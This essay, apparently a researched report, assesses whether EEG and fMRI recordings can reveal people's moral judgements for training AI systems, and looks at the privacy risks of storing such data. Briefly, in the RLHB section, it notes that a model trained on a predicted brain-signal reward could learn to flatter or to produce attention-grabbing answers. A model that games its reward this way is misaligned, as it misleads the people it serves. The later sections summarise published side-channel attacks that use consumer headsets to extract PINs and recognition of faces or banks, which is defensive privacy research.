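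She suspects that the labels were part of the problem, because they reflected what people in general, or people of a certain religion, were likely to think. In the Dutch survey, about 13 per cent of the men's answers went against their group's outlook. But these errors would not hide a strong signal. A decoder that identified each man's own opinion 70 per cent of the time would still agree with the group labels about 65 per cent of the time (0.87 × 0.7 + 0.13 × 0.3). The wrong labels would also make training harder, though probably not enough to reduce accuracy to chance.

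### Comments on the news

In their next experiments, Zander's group did use the participants' own answers. In *Decoding moral judgement from text*, Gherman and Zander (2024) ran a pilot study with three people, again using 64 electrodes. The participants watched 16 one-minute news clips about immigration, racism, sexism and homosexuality. After each clip they read ten comments, one word at a time, and pressed a key to agree, disagree or say they were unsure. The researchers had written the comments with help from ChatGPT, but told the participants that they came from strangers on the internet.

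The last word of each comment determined its moral position. For example, after a report on Uganda's laws against homosexuality, one comment ended by saying that gay people there deserve "freedom" and another that they deserve "prison". The researchers discarded a comment if the participant's answer wasn't the one they had expected.

The decoder distinguished agreement from disagreement with an average accuracy of 50 per cent using one set of time windows and 57 per cent using another. Only one person's result, 65 per cent, was significantly better than guessing. The decoder distinguished the morally charged last words from neutral words elsewhere in the comments with 77 to 78 per cent accuracy. Gherman and Zander concluded that decoding agreement needed more work, and planned to recruit people with clear moral views.

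They did this in a larger study. Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, used questionnaires to select students with egalitarian views, who could be expected to reject racist or sexist comments. They analysed data from 13 of them. The students did the same task with the news clips and also judged factual statements, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy." The researchers trained decoders for each student on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest:

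| Distinction | Accuracy in training (cross-validated) | Accuracy in the final test | Students above chance in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally charged or neutral word | 78% | 76% | 13 of 13 |
| Moral agreement or disagreement | 49% | 52% | 1 of 13 |
| True or false statement | 66% | 62% | 12 of 13 |

With a 5 per cent significance threshold, we would expect about one of the 13 students to pass by luck, so the results give no evidence that the decoder could detect agreement. Gherman and Zander acknowledge this and conclude that they can decode "moral salience", meaning that a word is morally charged, but not whether the reader agrees. Zander's company sells technology of this kind, so he had no commercial reason to report a failure, which makes the result more credible.

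The equipment and the decoder could detect that a student thought a factual statement was false, so they could pick up some fairly subtle reactions to text. But they couldn't detect that she thought a statement was immoral. One possible reason is that calling a kitten a puppy is surprising, while hostile comments under a news video are not. The students were also reading in a foreign language, which could have weakened their moral responses. Gherman and Zander suggest that this is why the false statements produced no N400. But the Dutch men were reading their own language, and Andreeßen couldn't decode their reactions either.

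### What did the successful decoder detect?

The most impressive figure in this research, the 78 per cent accuracy in telling morally charged words from neutral ones, may have little to do with morality. The neutral words were ones like "should", "about" and "concept" from the middle of a sentence. The moral words came at the end, after a cross on the screen had signalled that something important was coming. They also completed the meaning of the sentence, so the reader then knew which key to press. Gherman and Zander point out the differences in position, meaning and emotion, and describe comparing agreement with disagreement as the more direct test of moral processing.

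The guest's story about the €50 shows how many other things a decoder could mistake for a moral verdict.

*Emotional force.* The host might react just as strongly to a story about a car crash that was nobody's fault. But some evidence suggests that moral content has an effect separate from emotion. Gherman and Zander cite an experiment by Gantman and colleagues (2020) that controlled for how emotional and how pleasant the words were. Moral words still produced a larger late positive potential than other words, though this was again a difference between averages.

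*Surprise.* If the host had always thought her guest was honest, his story would surprise her even if she didn't mind what he did. According to Gherman and Zander, Leuthold and colleagues found that a brain response about 200 milliseconds after a word was larger both when the word violated readers' moral values and when it contradicted what they knew about the world.

*Word choice.* "Stole" might produce a different response from "kept" even in someone who saw nothing wrong with the act. In the news experiments, the comments participants were meant to accept ended in words like "freedom", "dignity" and "respect", and the others in words like "prison" and "punishment". All the students in the larger study had similar views, so the comments they agreed with nearly always ended in pleasant words. Even if the decoder had succeeded, it might only have learned to tell pleasant words from unpleasant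 ones. Gherman and Zander could have ruled this out by including people who held the opposite views, as Van Berkum and colleagues did.

A person can agree with a speaker because she disapproves of what the speaker is talking about. If a second guest says "You should have given it back", the host agrees with him because she thinks the first guest did wrong. A decoder for agreement would register approval, and the robot would have to work out what she was approving of. Similarly, in the news clips, a student who agreed with the comment that women in Iran deserve more independence was condemning what she had just seen.

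*Moral content.* A story told by a guest who returned the money would also be about honesty. A decoder that detects morally charged words would respond to both stories, even though the host admires one guest and disapproves of the other.

The last problem is the most serious for the proposal, because a machine doesn't need brain data to recognise moral content. A language model can identify from a transcript that both guests are talking about honesty. The host's brain data would be needed only to learn her verdict, which the decoder failed to detect.

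Gherman and Zander suggest that a chatbot could also use moral salience to learn which topics are sensitive for a particular user and change its tone. This seems a more realistic goal, since the chatbot wouldn't need to know which side the user was on. But it would need a brain response that is stronger in people who care more about a topic, and the study didn't test this. The researchers had deliberately chosen students who felt similarly about all four topics.

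### Predicting yes or no

In *Predicting participants' attitudes from patterns of event-related potentials*, Hundrieser, Mattes and Stahl (2021) used 61 electrodes to record EEG from 60 people as they read 90 sentences on nine topics, including war, abortion and nuclear power, and answered yes or no to each. The researchers trained a *support vector machine*, a method that finds the boundary that best separates two classes, on successive 10-millisecond slices of the recording. The support vector machine could predict a person's answer better than chance from 180 milliseconds after the decisive word, such as "acceptable". It could predict whether the person was for or against the topic from 170 milliseconds after the topic word, such as "wars".

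The labels were the participants' own answers. "Yes" and "no" appeared on the screen only after the sentence, in random positions, so the decoder couldn't have been detecting preparation to move one hand. Why did this decoder succeed when the other attempts failed?

Part of the explanation may be that Hundrieser and colleagues asked a different question. They wanted to know how early the brain's response contains any information about the answer, and a very small effect is enough for that. In Gherman and Zander's larger study, the accuracies for agreement varied between people with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With that variation, an average accuracy of only 52 per cent across 58 people would be about 2.5 standard errors above chance, which is statistically significant. But a robot that was right about the host 52 per cent of the time would still do little better than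 chance.

The result for topic words has another possible explanation. Each topic came up in ten sentences, and the researchers divided the sentences at random between training and testing. If a person opposed war, every sentence about war was in the "against" class, and some of those sentences were used for training and others for testing. The decoder could therefore have learned to recognize this person's brain response to the word "war" without detecting any opposition to it. To rule this out, the researchers could have trained the decoder on eight topics and tested it on the ninth.

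The result for the decisive words is harder to attribute to the words themselves, because "acceptable" can lead to a yes on one topic and a no on another. It is the best evidence so far that a single EEG response contains some information about a person's moral verdict.

### Brain scans and moral language models

fMRI might be expected to do better, since it can record from the whole brain. Hundrieser and colleagues describe an fMRI experiment by Wing and colleagues (2018) in which two regions of the frontal lobes were more active when people agreed with statements about social and political issues than when they disagreed. Wing and colleagues explain this by the regions' sensitivity to comparisons between oneself and others, such as whether they share an opinion. So the scans may also have shown agreement with a speaker and not a judgement about the issue.

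Other scanning experiments have looked at intent, which matters a great deal to moral judgement. The host would judge her guest differently if he had noticed the extra €50 only when he got home. Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, had people read about harm that somebody caused either on purpose or by accident. The two kinds of story produced different patterns of activity in the right temporoparietal junction, a region behind the ear involved in thinking about other people's minds. Individual differences in these patterns also predicted differences in people's moral judgements. In autistic adults, the researchers found no difference between the patterns for the two kinds of story.

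This result links the brain's response to individual moral judgement more closely than the EEG studies do. However, whether the harm was intentional is a fact about the story, which any reader already knows. The patterns could help show how much weight a person gives to intent in general, but not what she thinks of a particular act.

In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several small language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on these scans, on a collection of moral scenarios with human judgements, or on both. They then measured how well the models judged moral scenarios and how closely the models' internal activity corresponded to people's brain activity. Fine-tuning did not significantly improve this correspondence, even when the training included the scans. An improvement would have made the models more like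 the scanned participants as a group, but would not have taught them any one person's values.

### From a single verdict to a moral outlook

Most of these experiments used statements or pictures, but a household robot would have to learn from people's reactions to behavior, including its own. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann had 34 people watch what was supposedly an AI deciding whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. The participants consistently preferred it to spare pedestrians. This is closer to what the robot needs, though a choice that people reject will often also surprise them. *Decoding Moral and Non-moral Mental States*, by Riascos-Salas, Villota and colleagues, proposes a driving simulator in which people either make such decisions or watch them. The decoder would have to distinguish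 moral dilemmas from ordinary choices, such as which route to take. If it worked, it would again show that a machine can detect from brain activity when someone is dealing with a moral subject, but the simulator's software already has that information.

A brain response that reflects disagreement may also be a poor predictor of behavior. PsyPost's *Brainwave patterns and politics* describes a study in which people's N400 responses did not reliably predict how they later voted.

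Suppose the robot used a decoder like this to model its host's moral outlook. Suppose also, generously, that the 52 per cent in Gherman and Zander's final test reflects a real ability to detect disapproval, and that the decoder's errors are independent. Each label then changes the odds by a factor of 52/48, so going from even odds to 95 per cent certainty takes 37 more correct labels than wrong ones. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about four per hundred reactions, so the robot would need to observe more than 900 reactions to the same kind of act.

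That would settle one question, such as whether she minds people keeping extra change. But her answer may depend on whether the cashier had to make up the loss, whether the guest was poor, whether he noticed in time, whether the shop had cheated him before and whether he is a friend. These five circumstances alone give 32 versions, and the robot would need nearly 30,000 reactions to cover them at 900 each. A good model could generalise across versions and need far fewer, but most of its information about honesty would then have come from somewhere other than her brain.

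## Is a brain response good evidence of what a person values?

Even if the robot could reliably detect a certain response in the host's brain, it would still have to work out what that response has to do with her values.

### What behaviour leaves out

The strongest general case for brain recordings comes from Donoso, who set it out in January 2026. His paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own, and he works for Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne. The argument uses three quantities that change over time t:

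- B(t) is all the activity in a person's brain.
- A(t) is what the person observably does, such as speaking, writing or pressing a rating button.
- B*(t) is a recording of the brain, which approximates B(t).

Every voluntary action originates in the brain, so Donoso treats a person's actions as partly a product of their brain activity. Today's AI models learn about people almost entirely from their actions. Donoso hypothesizes that brain recordings capture some activity that never shows up in a person's actions, and that a model could learn from it.

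Donoso lists hesitations, efforts and rejected alternatives among the things a brain recording might reveal. For example, a host might call a guest's dessert "unusual" when he asks what she thinks of it. Her behaviour consists only of that word, but her brain activity would also include her distaste, a blunter word she decided against and the effort of being kind.

People almost certainly have evaluations they don't express, and the fMRI studies found traces of liking even in people who were judging something else. But the argument also requires the extra information in a recording to concern values. While the host tastes the dessert, her brain also regulates her breathing, recognises faces and plans her next sentence, and the electrodes pick up her chewing. A decoder then has to be able to extract the evaluation. This can fail even when average responses differ, as attempts to decode moral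 agreement from single responses show. Finally, the result has to be useful enough to justify making the recordings. Donoso accepts that they are noisy, expensive and different for each person, and he doesn't assume that existing datasets are large enough.

### Reinforcement learning from the human brain

Donoso proposes adding a brain signal to RLHF, and calls the result *reinforcement learning from human brain* (RLHB). People would rate a language model's answers while a headset or scanner recorded their brain activity. Training would then push the model towards answers for which this total is high on average:

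r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the prompt and y is the answer. The first term, r, is the score from a reward model trained on people's ratings, as in ordinary RLHF. B is a number derived from activity in the brain's valuation regions, and α sets its weight. The last term, weighted by β, is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It compares the probability π that the model now gives the answer with the probability π_ref that the original model gave it.

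Suppose the reward model gives a flattering answer 1.0 and a frank one 0.8, while the brain signal is −0.5 for the flattering answer and +0.5 for the frank one. Ignoring the last term, the flattering answer scores higher when α is 0.1 (0.95 to 0.85), but the frank answer scores higher when α is 0.4 (1.0 to 0.8). The engineers who tuned the same kind of weight for a robot arm could count how often the arm succeeded. There is no such count here, so someone would have to decide whether to trust the raters' judgments or their brain signals before choosing α.

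During training, the model also produces huge numbers of answers that no human will read. The reward model scores these by extrapolating from the answers people have rated. Donoso suggests doing the same for B, with a second model that learns from the recordings to predict the brain's response to a new answer. The language model would then learn to produce answers that raise the predicted response. If the signal partly reflects salience, as the cursor signal did, training would reward answers for grabbing attention.

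Donoso intends the brain signal to complement ratings, not replace them. He expects that adding EEG to a rating session would increase its cost only marginally, though he gives no figures. But EEG barely picks up signals from the regions he names as sources for B, and fMRI would require every rater to work inside a scanner. He cites, as possible early evidence for the approach, the image-generation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose participants were deliberately rating every image.

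### When would brain data be worth collecting?

According to Donoso, brain data are useful if they are cheaper than behavioural data, or if they provide information that behaviour cannot. Donoso takes these two conditions from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer.

To assess the first condition, Mineault and colleagues compare how much information different sources provide. They measure it in *bits*, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. These are some of the rates they collected:

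| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| EEG, spelling by looking at flickering targets | 16.9 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 |
| EEG, other spelling | 1.3 |
| fNIRS, choosing among three options | 0.08 |

The high EEG rate comes from a reactive interface, which Mineault and colleagues consider less relevant to training AI. A spontaneous reaction carries much less information than any deliberate spelling task. If a decoder distinguishes two equally likely reactions with accuracy p, each reaction supplies 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits, which is about 0.12 bits at 70 per cent accuracy. If the host answers a question instead, and her answer reflects her real opinion 95 per cent of the time, it supplies about 0.71 bits, or six times as much.

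However, the reactions take no effort from the host. If she already wears a headset for some other reason, and it works without calibration, six reactions could well be less trouble to collect than the answer to one question. Better hardware might therefore eventually meet the first condition, at least for judgements that a decoder can detect reasonably well.

Mineault and colleagues list three candidates for the second condition: moral judgements, skills that people can't explain, and states such as malice or sycophancy, where the question is whether behaviour matches what is going on inside. Behaviour could have supplied the information in the dinner party example, because even though the host kept quiet about the interruption, the robot could ask her about it the next morning. The condition applies to people who can't communicate, people who would lie, and reactions that a person doesn't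 notice or soon forgets.

It is hard to check a decoder on reactions that people hide or don't notice. Researchers check decoders by comparing their output with what people report or choose, and in these cases the reports are false or missing. They could train the decoder on reactions that people report honestly and hope that it also works on hidden and unnoticed ones. Later choices offer an indirect test, as they did in the fMRI study of people judging age. But the less a reaction shows in behaviour, the harder it is to check that the decoder has identified it correctly.

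### Reasoning backwards from the brain

Neuroscientists usually reason from a mental process to the brain. For example, they give people a language task and observe which regions become active. The robot has to reason in the opposite direction, from a response in the host's brain to what she thinks. Poldrack calls this *reverse inference* in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). He describes it as an "epidemic" in his field and includes his own papers in the criticism.

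In one study, researchers scanned female rats and found more activity in the striatum when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. This would follow if only reward could activate the striatum, but the striatum may respond to other things too.

A robot could confuse disapproval with surprise in the same way. Suppose 100 things happen during the dinner. The host disapproves of ten, 20 surprise her without bothering her, and the other 70 leave her unmoved. A certain brain response follows 80 per cent of the events she disapproves of, 60 per cent of the harmless surprises and none of the rest. The robot will detect the response 20 times, eight times after something she disapproved of and 12 times after a harmless surprise. When it detects the response, the probability that she disapproves is therefore only 40 per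 cent.

In this example the response really did occur all 20 times, so the recording is perfect and a better headset would not help. The strength of the evidence depends on how selective the response is. If it followed only one of the 20 harmless surprises, eight out of nine detections (89 per cent) would mark disapproval.

Poldrack estimated how selectively Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, responds to language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19 per cent of those that involved language and 8 per cent of those that didn't. Activity there therefore multiplies the odds that a person is processing language by about 2.3, which would raise a starting probability of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. By a common convention, this counts as weak evidence, even though Broca's area is one of the best-known language areas.

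Poldrack also found that the inference was weaker for larger regions. Activity in a cube 4 millimetres wide multiplied the odds by 4.5, while activity in a cube 40 millimetres wide multiplied them by only 1.7. This is discouraging for EEG because each electrode picks up activity from a wide area, although EEG's precise timing may make up for some of the loss.

People are especially tempted to use reverse inference to study attitudes. In *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, Poldrack quotes a claim that people with a low opinion of the American politician John Edwards felt disgust at his picture. The evidence was that their insula became more active. In the auction studies, however, activity in parts of the insula rose with the amount people were willing to pay for a snack.

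A decoder has an advantage over this kind of reasoning because it uses a pattern of activity across many electrodes and moments, which may be more selective than activity in one region. But it can learn only the distinctions in its training examples. If everything the host disliked during calibration was also unexpected, a decoder could score well by detecting surprise. To prevent this, researchers would have to include pleasant surprises, such as an old friend at the door, and predictable annoyances, such as a guest who tells the same joke every year.

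### When a person rejects her own reaction

Even a perfectly selective signal of disapproval might mislead the robot. Suppose the host grew up in a family that made fun of people with a certain regional accent. When a new guest speaks with that accent, she briefly distrusts him. She recognises the feeling, thinks it is unfair and makes a point of talking to him. A robot that correctly detected her first reaction but treated it as one of her values might serve this guest last or leave people like him off the next invitation list.

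The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this structure in his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have first-order desires, such as a desire to take a drug, and higher-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that craving not to move him to act. If he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will, in a sense that doesn't apply to an addict who is happy with his craving. Similarly, the host wants to be fair to her guest and doesn't want her distrust to influence how she treats him. That wish is a better guide to her values than the distrust is.

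In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of AI research in general. They point out that "preference" can mean a tendency to choose something, a feeling of liking it, or a judgement that it is better overall. These can differ. The host may like a rich dessert more than fruit, choose the fruit, and judge that her guests' enjoyment matters more than either. A brain response is at best evidence of what she likes, but the robot needs to know her overall judgement.

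Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as kindness and honesty, then weighs the results against each other where she can, and finally decides. An early brain response may reflect only one of these evaluations, before any weighing. Sometimes a person can't weigh two values against each other, as in their example of choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a prosperous one without political freedom. A single number like B in Donoso's formula can't represent this. Ordinary reward models have the same limitation, and adding a brain signal doesn't remove it.

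Donoso counts it as an advantage that some valuation processes are automatic, because this gives the data "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". The host, however, rejects her automatic reaction. Donoso could correctly reply that this rejection also happens in her brain, and he does propose recording signs of self-control alongside signs of value. But the cursor decoder used less than half a second of activity after each movement. The host might reconsider her distrust several seconds later, or at bedtime, when no event marks the moment and the robot has already recorded her reaction.

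Sometimes, though, a person's immediate reaction is better than her considered judgment. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing something wrong. His sympathy for Jim is better than the principles he has learned. The host might likewise feel uneasy when a friend tells a joke about his wife, dismiss her own unease as oversensitivity, and realise years later that it was right. A record of her reactions might have helped her to see this sooner. But a brain response can't show whether a reaction is a prejudice she should overcome or a concern she should take seriously. She would have to examine her reasons to find out.

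### Spoken answers are distorted too

Defenders of brain data can object that this standard is unfair. People give polite answers, lose patience with long questionnaires and often don't know why they did something. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that what people say about an experience depends on when somebody asks them, and Poldrack points out that reverse inference is also a problem for behavioural data. If the host tells the robot that an interruption was "fine", she may approve of it, or she may be sparing a guest embarrassment or trying to end the conversation.

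Brain data could help most when people are being polite. Suppose the robot asks in front of the guest, and the host says "fine" 90 per cent of the time when she minded and always when she didn't. Her answer is then almost worthless as evidence. If the odds that she minded were even beforehand, "fine" lowers them only to 0.9 to 1. A decoder that is right just 70 per cent of the time gives better evidence here. A single label of disapproval from it multiplies the odds by 7/3, raising them to 2.1 to 1, or a probability of 68 per cent.

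But the robot could wait until the guest has left and ask in private. An honest answer would be much stronger evidence than the decoder's label. Comparing brain data with bad questions therefore exaggerates its benefit, and a fair comparison would use good questions, asked at the right time and not too often.

Fatigue doesn't clearly favour either source. A tired rater clicks carelessly, but tiredness also changes the EEG.

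Poor self-knowledge is the hardest of the three to deal with. If the host is wrong about what bothers her, her answers will mislead the robot. But a decoder usually learns from labels based on people's own answers, so it will tend to learn her mistakes too. If the decoder and the host disagree, that alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. The robot would need a third kind of evidence, such as what she does when acting on the value means giving something up. If the decoder indicates that interruptions bother her, and she says they don't but switches the robot off before every dinner party, her behaviour supports the decoder.

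### From one person's reactions to a norm

A norm is a group's shared expectation, so no amount of data about one person can establish it. Suppose the host reacts whenever a guest starts eating before everyone has food. This may be a rule in her circle, a habit from her childhood or a private irritation, and her brain recordings would look the same in all three cases. To tell which it is, the robot would need to know what the other guests expect and what they think she expects of them. She might also know that a norm exists and feel nothing when somebody breaks it.

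Combining many people's reactions would provide some of the missing evidence. If 70 out of 100 guests react with disapproval to the person who starts eating early, the irritation is clearly shared. But several questions would remain open.

Dinner guests might react to someone who starts eating early only because they expect other guests to mind. The expectation that people wait would then be real, but everyone might be relieved to give it up. The guests' brain responses to the early eater wouldn't reveal this, but a conversation at the table might.

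The strength of a reaction is also hard to compare between people. One guest's EEG response may be larger than another's because their skull is thinner or the electrodes make better contact. A system that added up the responses would give that guest more influence over the norm for no good reason.

Averaging can hide disagreement completely. The responses of the strict Christians and the non-religious men in the Dutch survey would largely cancel out if averaged together, and the result would look like the response of people with no opinion. Donoso suggests that noisy brain data may be good enough for training a general AI model, because training can rely on group statistics. That may be right about random noise, but averaging also removes the differences between people's values, which are part of what the model needs to learn.

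Most importantly, the number of people who react doesn't show whether anybody should act on the reaction. Suppose 70 of the 100 guests feel uncomfortable when two men hold hands. A robot that treated this as a norm and asked the couple to stop would be enforcing a prejudice, perhaps one that many of the 70 disapprove of in themselves. It would also be ignoring the couple's objection that their behaviour harms nobody, because counting reactions doesn't take objections into account.

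For reasons like these, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that combined preferences may not reflect either people's welfare or what is acceptable. They suggest that the people affected should negotiate and agree on standards for each role that an AI system fills, such as household assistant. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 papers and draws from them a definition of value alignment that also includes balancing the conflicting demands of different groups. Brain data might reveal something the people negotiating had overlooked, for example that older guests find the robot's voice stressful. They would still have to discuss what to do about it, and some might change their minds during the discussion.

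### Confirming, weighting and storing uncertainty

The safest way to use a brain response may be as a reason to ask a question. Poldrack (2008) similarly expects reverse inference to be most useful in research for guiding further experiments. In the example with 100 events, the robot detected the response 20 times. By asking the host about those 20 events, it would find eight of the ten that she disapproved of. Without the brain signal, it would have to ask about all 100 to find the ten, so the signal would save 80 questions but miss two cases. The robot should also ask about a few of the other events at random, because otherwise it would never discover what kinds of disapproval it misses.

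The wording of the question also matters. The host who distrusted her guest's accent could honestly answer yes to "Did that bother you?" and no to "Should I take that into account in future?", because only the second question is about whether she endorses her reaction. Her answer may still be wrong, and if the robot asks too often, she may say anything to make it stop. But asking her to confirm an inference lets her reject it before the robot acts on it.

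Another option is to let people's ratings determine the direction of learning and use brain signals only to decide how much each rating counts. Donoso includes this among his suggestions, with signals of confidence as the weights. When a person prefers answer A to answer B, a reward model normally learns by reducing −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). A weighted version would reduce

−w log σ(r(A) − r(B))

where w is between 0 and 1. A comparison with a w of 0.2 would then have a fifth of the usual influence on that step of the training. Because w is never negative, a misread brain signal could make the system ignore a good rating but could not reverse it. In RLHB, by contrast, the brain term can outvote the ratings.

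The drawback of weighting answers by confidence is that a confident rater may not have good judgement. A prejudiced rater who answers without hesitation could have more influence than one who feels unsure because they see both sides of a hard question. Developers can also get the same information more cheaply by asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer, as Anthropic did in its early work.

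A robot can also store the probability of each interpretation instead of choosing one. In the example above, it would record a 40 per cent probability of disapproval and a 60 per cent probability of harmless surprise. A later answer from the host can then correct the entry. If the robot had stored only "disapproved", it would have no record that surprise was possible. Mineault and colleagues describe a similar technique in image recognition, where *soft labels* allow an image to belong partly to several categories, and report that it can lead to models that generalise better.

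These probabilities are useful only if they are accurate. Of the entries that give disapproval a 40 per cent probability, about 40 per cent should be cases where the host did disapprove, and the robot can check this only by asking her about some of them. The list of explanations also has to include the right one. An entry that lists only disapproval and surprise leaves out the possibility that she disapproved but thinks she was wrong to.

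Weighting and stored uncertainty limit the damage when the robot misreads the host's reaction. They don't help when it reads her reaction correctly but she rejects that reaction, so the robot has to ask her to confirm. Her confirmation covers only her own attitude. If she says the robot may interrupt her guests, it still doesn't know whether they mind.

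## What could a stored record of someone's judgements reveal, and what protects it?

The robot can only make its inferences about its host more reliable by keeping more information about her. It needs a description of each scene, her answers to its questions, and many of her reactions, since a few would be unreliable. The resulting file could contain opinions she has never told anyone, as well as opinions wrongly attributed to her.

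The robot could store three kinds of data:

- *Raw recordings* are the voltages at each electrode, measured hundreds of times a second. Nobody can see an opinion in them, but anyone with a suitable decoder can analyse them again later, for purposes the host never considered.
- *Decoded states* are the decoder's estimates, such as "disapproval, 70 per cent, 8.14 pm", stored with a description of the scene.
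- The *user model* contains the robot's conclusions from all these entries, such as a 93 per cent probability that she dislikes interruptions of guests.

A thief needs expertise to learn anything from the raw recordings, but may be able to learn something from the user model just by reading it.

### A week of harmless entries

Suppose a future decoder could distinguish approval from disapproval of everyday events, which Gherman and Zander's decoder could not do for moral statements. One week in the host's file might look like this:

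| Day | What happened | Decoded reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The radio reports that nurses will strike for higher pay | Approval |
| Tuesday | A neighbour makes fun of people who pray before meals | Disapproval |
| Wednesday | A friend says he pays his cleaner in cash to avoid tax | No disapproval |
| Thursday | Two women kiss in a film | Strong approval |
| Friday | The news reports a plan to cut unemployment benefit | Disapproval |
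| Saturday | A guest mentions that her sister has had an abortion | Disapproval |
| Sunday | Church bells ring during breakfast | Approval |

A stranger who read this might conclude that the host is left-wing and religious, opposes abortion, is attracted to women and doesn't mind tax evasion. She has never discussed any of this with the robot. But every entry also has a more ordinary explanation. Her mother may have been a nurse, and the kiss may have been the happy ending of a two-hour love story. On Saturday she may have objected to the guest revealing her sister's secret.

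One entry is therefore weak evidence, but many entries together can be strong evidence, as with the interruptions. Suppose one adult in five supports a certain party, and 80 per cent of its supporters approve of news like Monday's, compared with 40 per cent of other people. A decoder that is right 70 per cent of the time will report approval for 62 per cent of supporters (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 46 per cent of other people (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3). Each report of approval multiplies the odds that the host supports the party by 62/46, or about 1.35. If the reports are independent, five reports of approval raise the probability from 20 to 53 per cent, and ten raise it to 83 per cent.

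Some of the most sensitive information in the table comes from the robot's microphone, not from the host's brain. The microphone picked up the remark about the abortion, and neither the guest nor her sister had agreed to have it in the file.

Researchers have also looked for private attitudes in the brain data themselves. Xia, Duch and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces*, review studies that link EEG to opinions of politicians, personality, eating disorders and alcohol problems, and fMRI to racial bias and smoking. They take these studies as evidence that brain data can reveal such things. Some of the studies don't justify that conclusion, because a correlation across a group may be far too weak to classify one person. But a company that keeps raw recordings can analyse them again with better decoders, so when the host hands hers over, she can't know what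 they will eventually reveal.

### Extracting secrets with a headset

An attacker could also use a headset to find out facts about someone, such as which bank they use. *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Martinovic, Davies and colleagues, 2012) was the first study of this risk with a consumer device. It used Emotiv's EPOC, a gaming headset with 14 electrodes and its own app store. Any app could read the raw EEG and control what appeared on the screen, so a malicious game could show its user pictures and record the reaction to each one.

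The attack used the P300, a brain response that tends to be larger when people see something meaningful to them. For about 90 seconds, 28 students watched images flash repeatedly for a quarter of a second each. A classifier then picked the image whose responses most suggested that it was meaningful to the student. Its first guess was right for about 20 per cent of participants when the target was a debit card, a familiar face or the first digit of a PIN. It was right for about 30 per cent when the target was the area where they lived, and for almost 60 per cent when it was their month of birth. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time for a digit and 8 per cent for a month.

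The experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Participants had just memorised the PIN and knew they would have to enter its first digit afterwards. The screen showed a question about their month of birth before the months appeared, and in the location test they counted how often their own area lit up. An early version with bank logos failed because the participants recognised all the banks. Martinovic and colleagues had more success with pictures of cards and cash machines, because people tend to recognise only those of their own bank.

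Users might become suspicious of a game that flashes credit cards at them. In *Using EEG-Based BCI Devices to Subliminally Probe for Private Information* (2013), Frank, Hwu and colleagues therefore tried to hide the pictures. Twenty-seven people watched 15 minutes of a Charlie Chaplin film in which a face appeared every five seconds for 13.3 milliseconds. The face was either a portrait of Barack Obama, then the US president, or a face blurred beyond recognition. A classifier trained on an earlier counting task was used to identify which of three things each viewer recognised: Obama, the blurred face or the film without a hidden picture. It was right for 18 of the 27, compared with about nine expected by chance. Seven participants recognised Obama's face, and five noticed nothing unusual.

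This result is weaker than it looks. Obama's portrait was sharp, always appeared in the top right corner and was shown only a third as often as the other face, which was blurred and moved between the remaining corners. The classifier may therefore have detected these differences rather than whether the viewer knew the face. To rule this out, the researchers could have shown equally sharp faces in the same positions, with a different familiar face for each participant. They also used laboratory equipment with 64 electrodes and gel, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack would work with a consumer headset.

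In *Side-channel attacks against the human brain* (2018), Lange, Massart and colleagues used the real PINs of eight people. Each participant saw their own PIN and five random ones, 150 times each, while 32 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers could extract partial information about the PINs with confidence. They expect it to be much harder to recover a complete PIN from all 10,000 possibilities, partly because other codes, such as 0000, can also seem familiar. According to Xia and colleagues, another group recorded EEG while people typed PINs and passwords, without using flashing pictures, and guessed what they were typing more accurately than chance with both a consumer headset and a medical one.

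Most of these attacks detect whether somebody recognises something, which is easier than detecting what they think of it. They also need many repetitions. An attacker with access to a user model could skip this work, because the robot would already have collected repeated reactions and matched them to descriptions of events. Krol and Zander acknowledge in *Create no evil* that computers could abuse the technology behind the cursor experiment to learn people's preferences without their knowledge.

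### Recognising the person in an anonymous recording

Companies often promise to remove names from brain data before analysing them. But EEG differs from person to person, so someone with another recording of the same person might be able to match the two.

The largest test of this comes from research on using EEG in place of a password. *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2025) analysed 6,007 sessions from 345 people. It measured the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. The rate was 6.7 per cent when the recordings were a day apart and 14.3 per cent when they were a year apart. Using four seconds of EEG instead of one reduced errors by about 40 per cent. Cutting the number of electrodes from 93 to as few as four increased errors relatively little,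 although all the data came from medical-grade headsets.

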